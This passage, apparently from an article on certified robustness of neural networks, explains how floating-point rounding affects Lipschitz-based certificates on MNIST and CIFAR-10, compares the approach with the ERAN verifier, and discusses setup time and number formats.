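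Much of the allowance is caution rather than actual rounding error. For the last column, Murray also ran each network on the test inputs in float64, a 64-bit format with far smaller errors. The differences between the two runs give a tighter bound on the rounding at each input, and the float64 run also gives the actual sizes of the numbers inside the network. Using these measurements recovers more than half of the loss on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, only 9 of the 9,574 images certified under exact arithmetic still lack a certificate that allows for rounding.

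ERAN, a verifier that can also account for rounding, lost far more certified accuracy on most of these tasks. Murray made the test easier for ERAN by using an L-infinity ball inside the L2 ball and by undercounting its float32 rounding, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 41.3% to 3.0%. ERAN adds a rounding term to every product it analyses, and these terms compound through the network, while the Lipschitz method deducts from the margin only once.

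The new certifier is also faster to set up than the verified one. It runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven bound on the rounding error to the result. On CIFAR-10, setup took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, and each layer's bound agreed with the exact-fraction version to about ten significant digits. Certifying an input then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds. Murray proved the theorems in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program isn't verified.

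The number format matters more than any of these refinements. For networks in float64, the allowance removes no certificates on any of the six datasets. In float16, the test certifies nothing because the worst-case error bounds become too large. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which uses reduced precision so that keeping its matrices orthogonal takes less computation. Whether its Lipschitz constant is really 1 therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just the final certification step.
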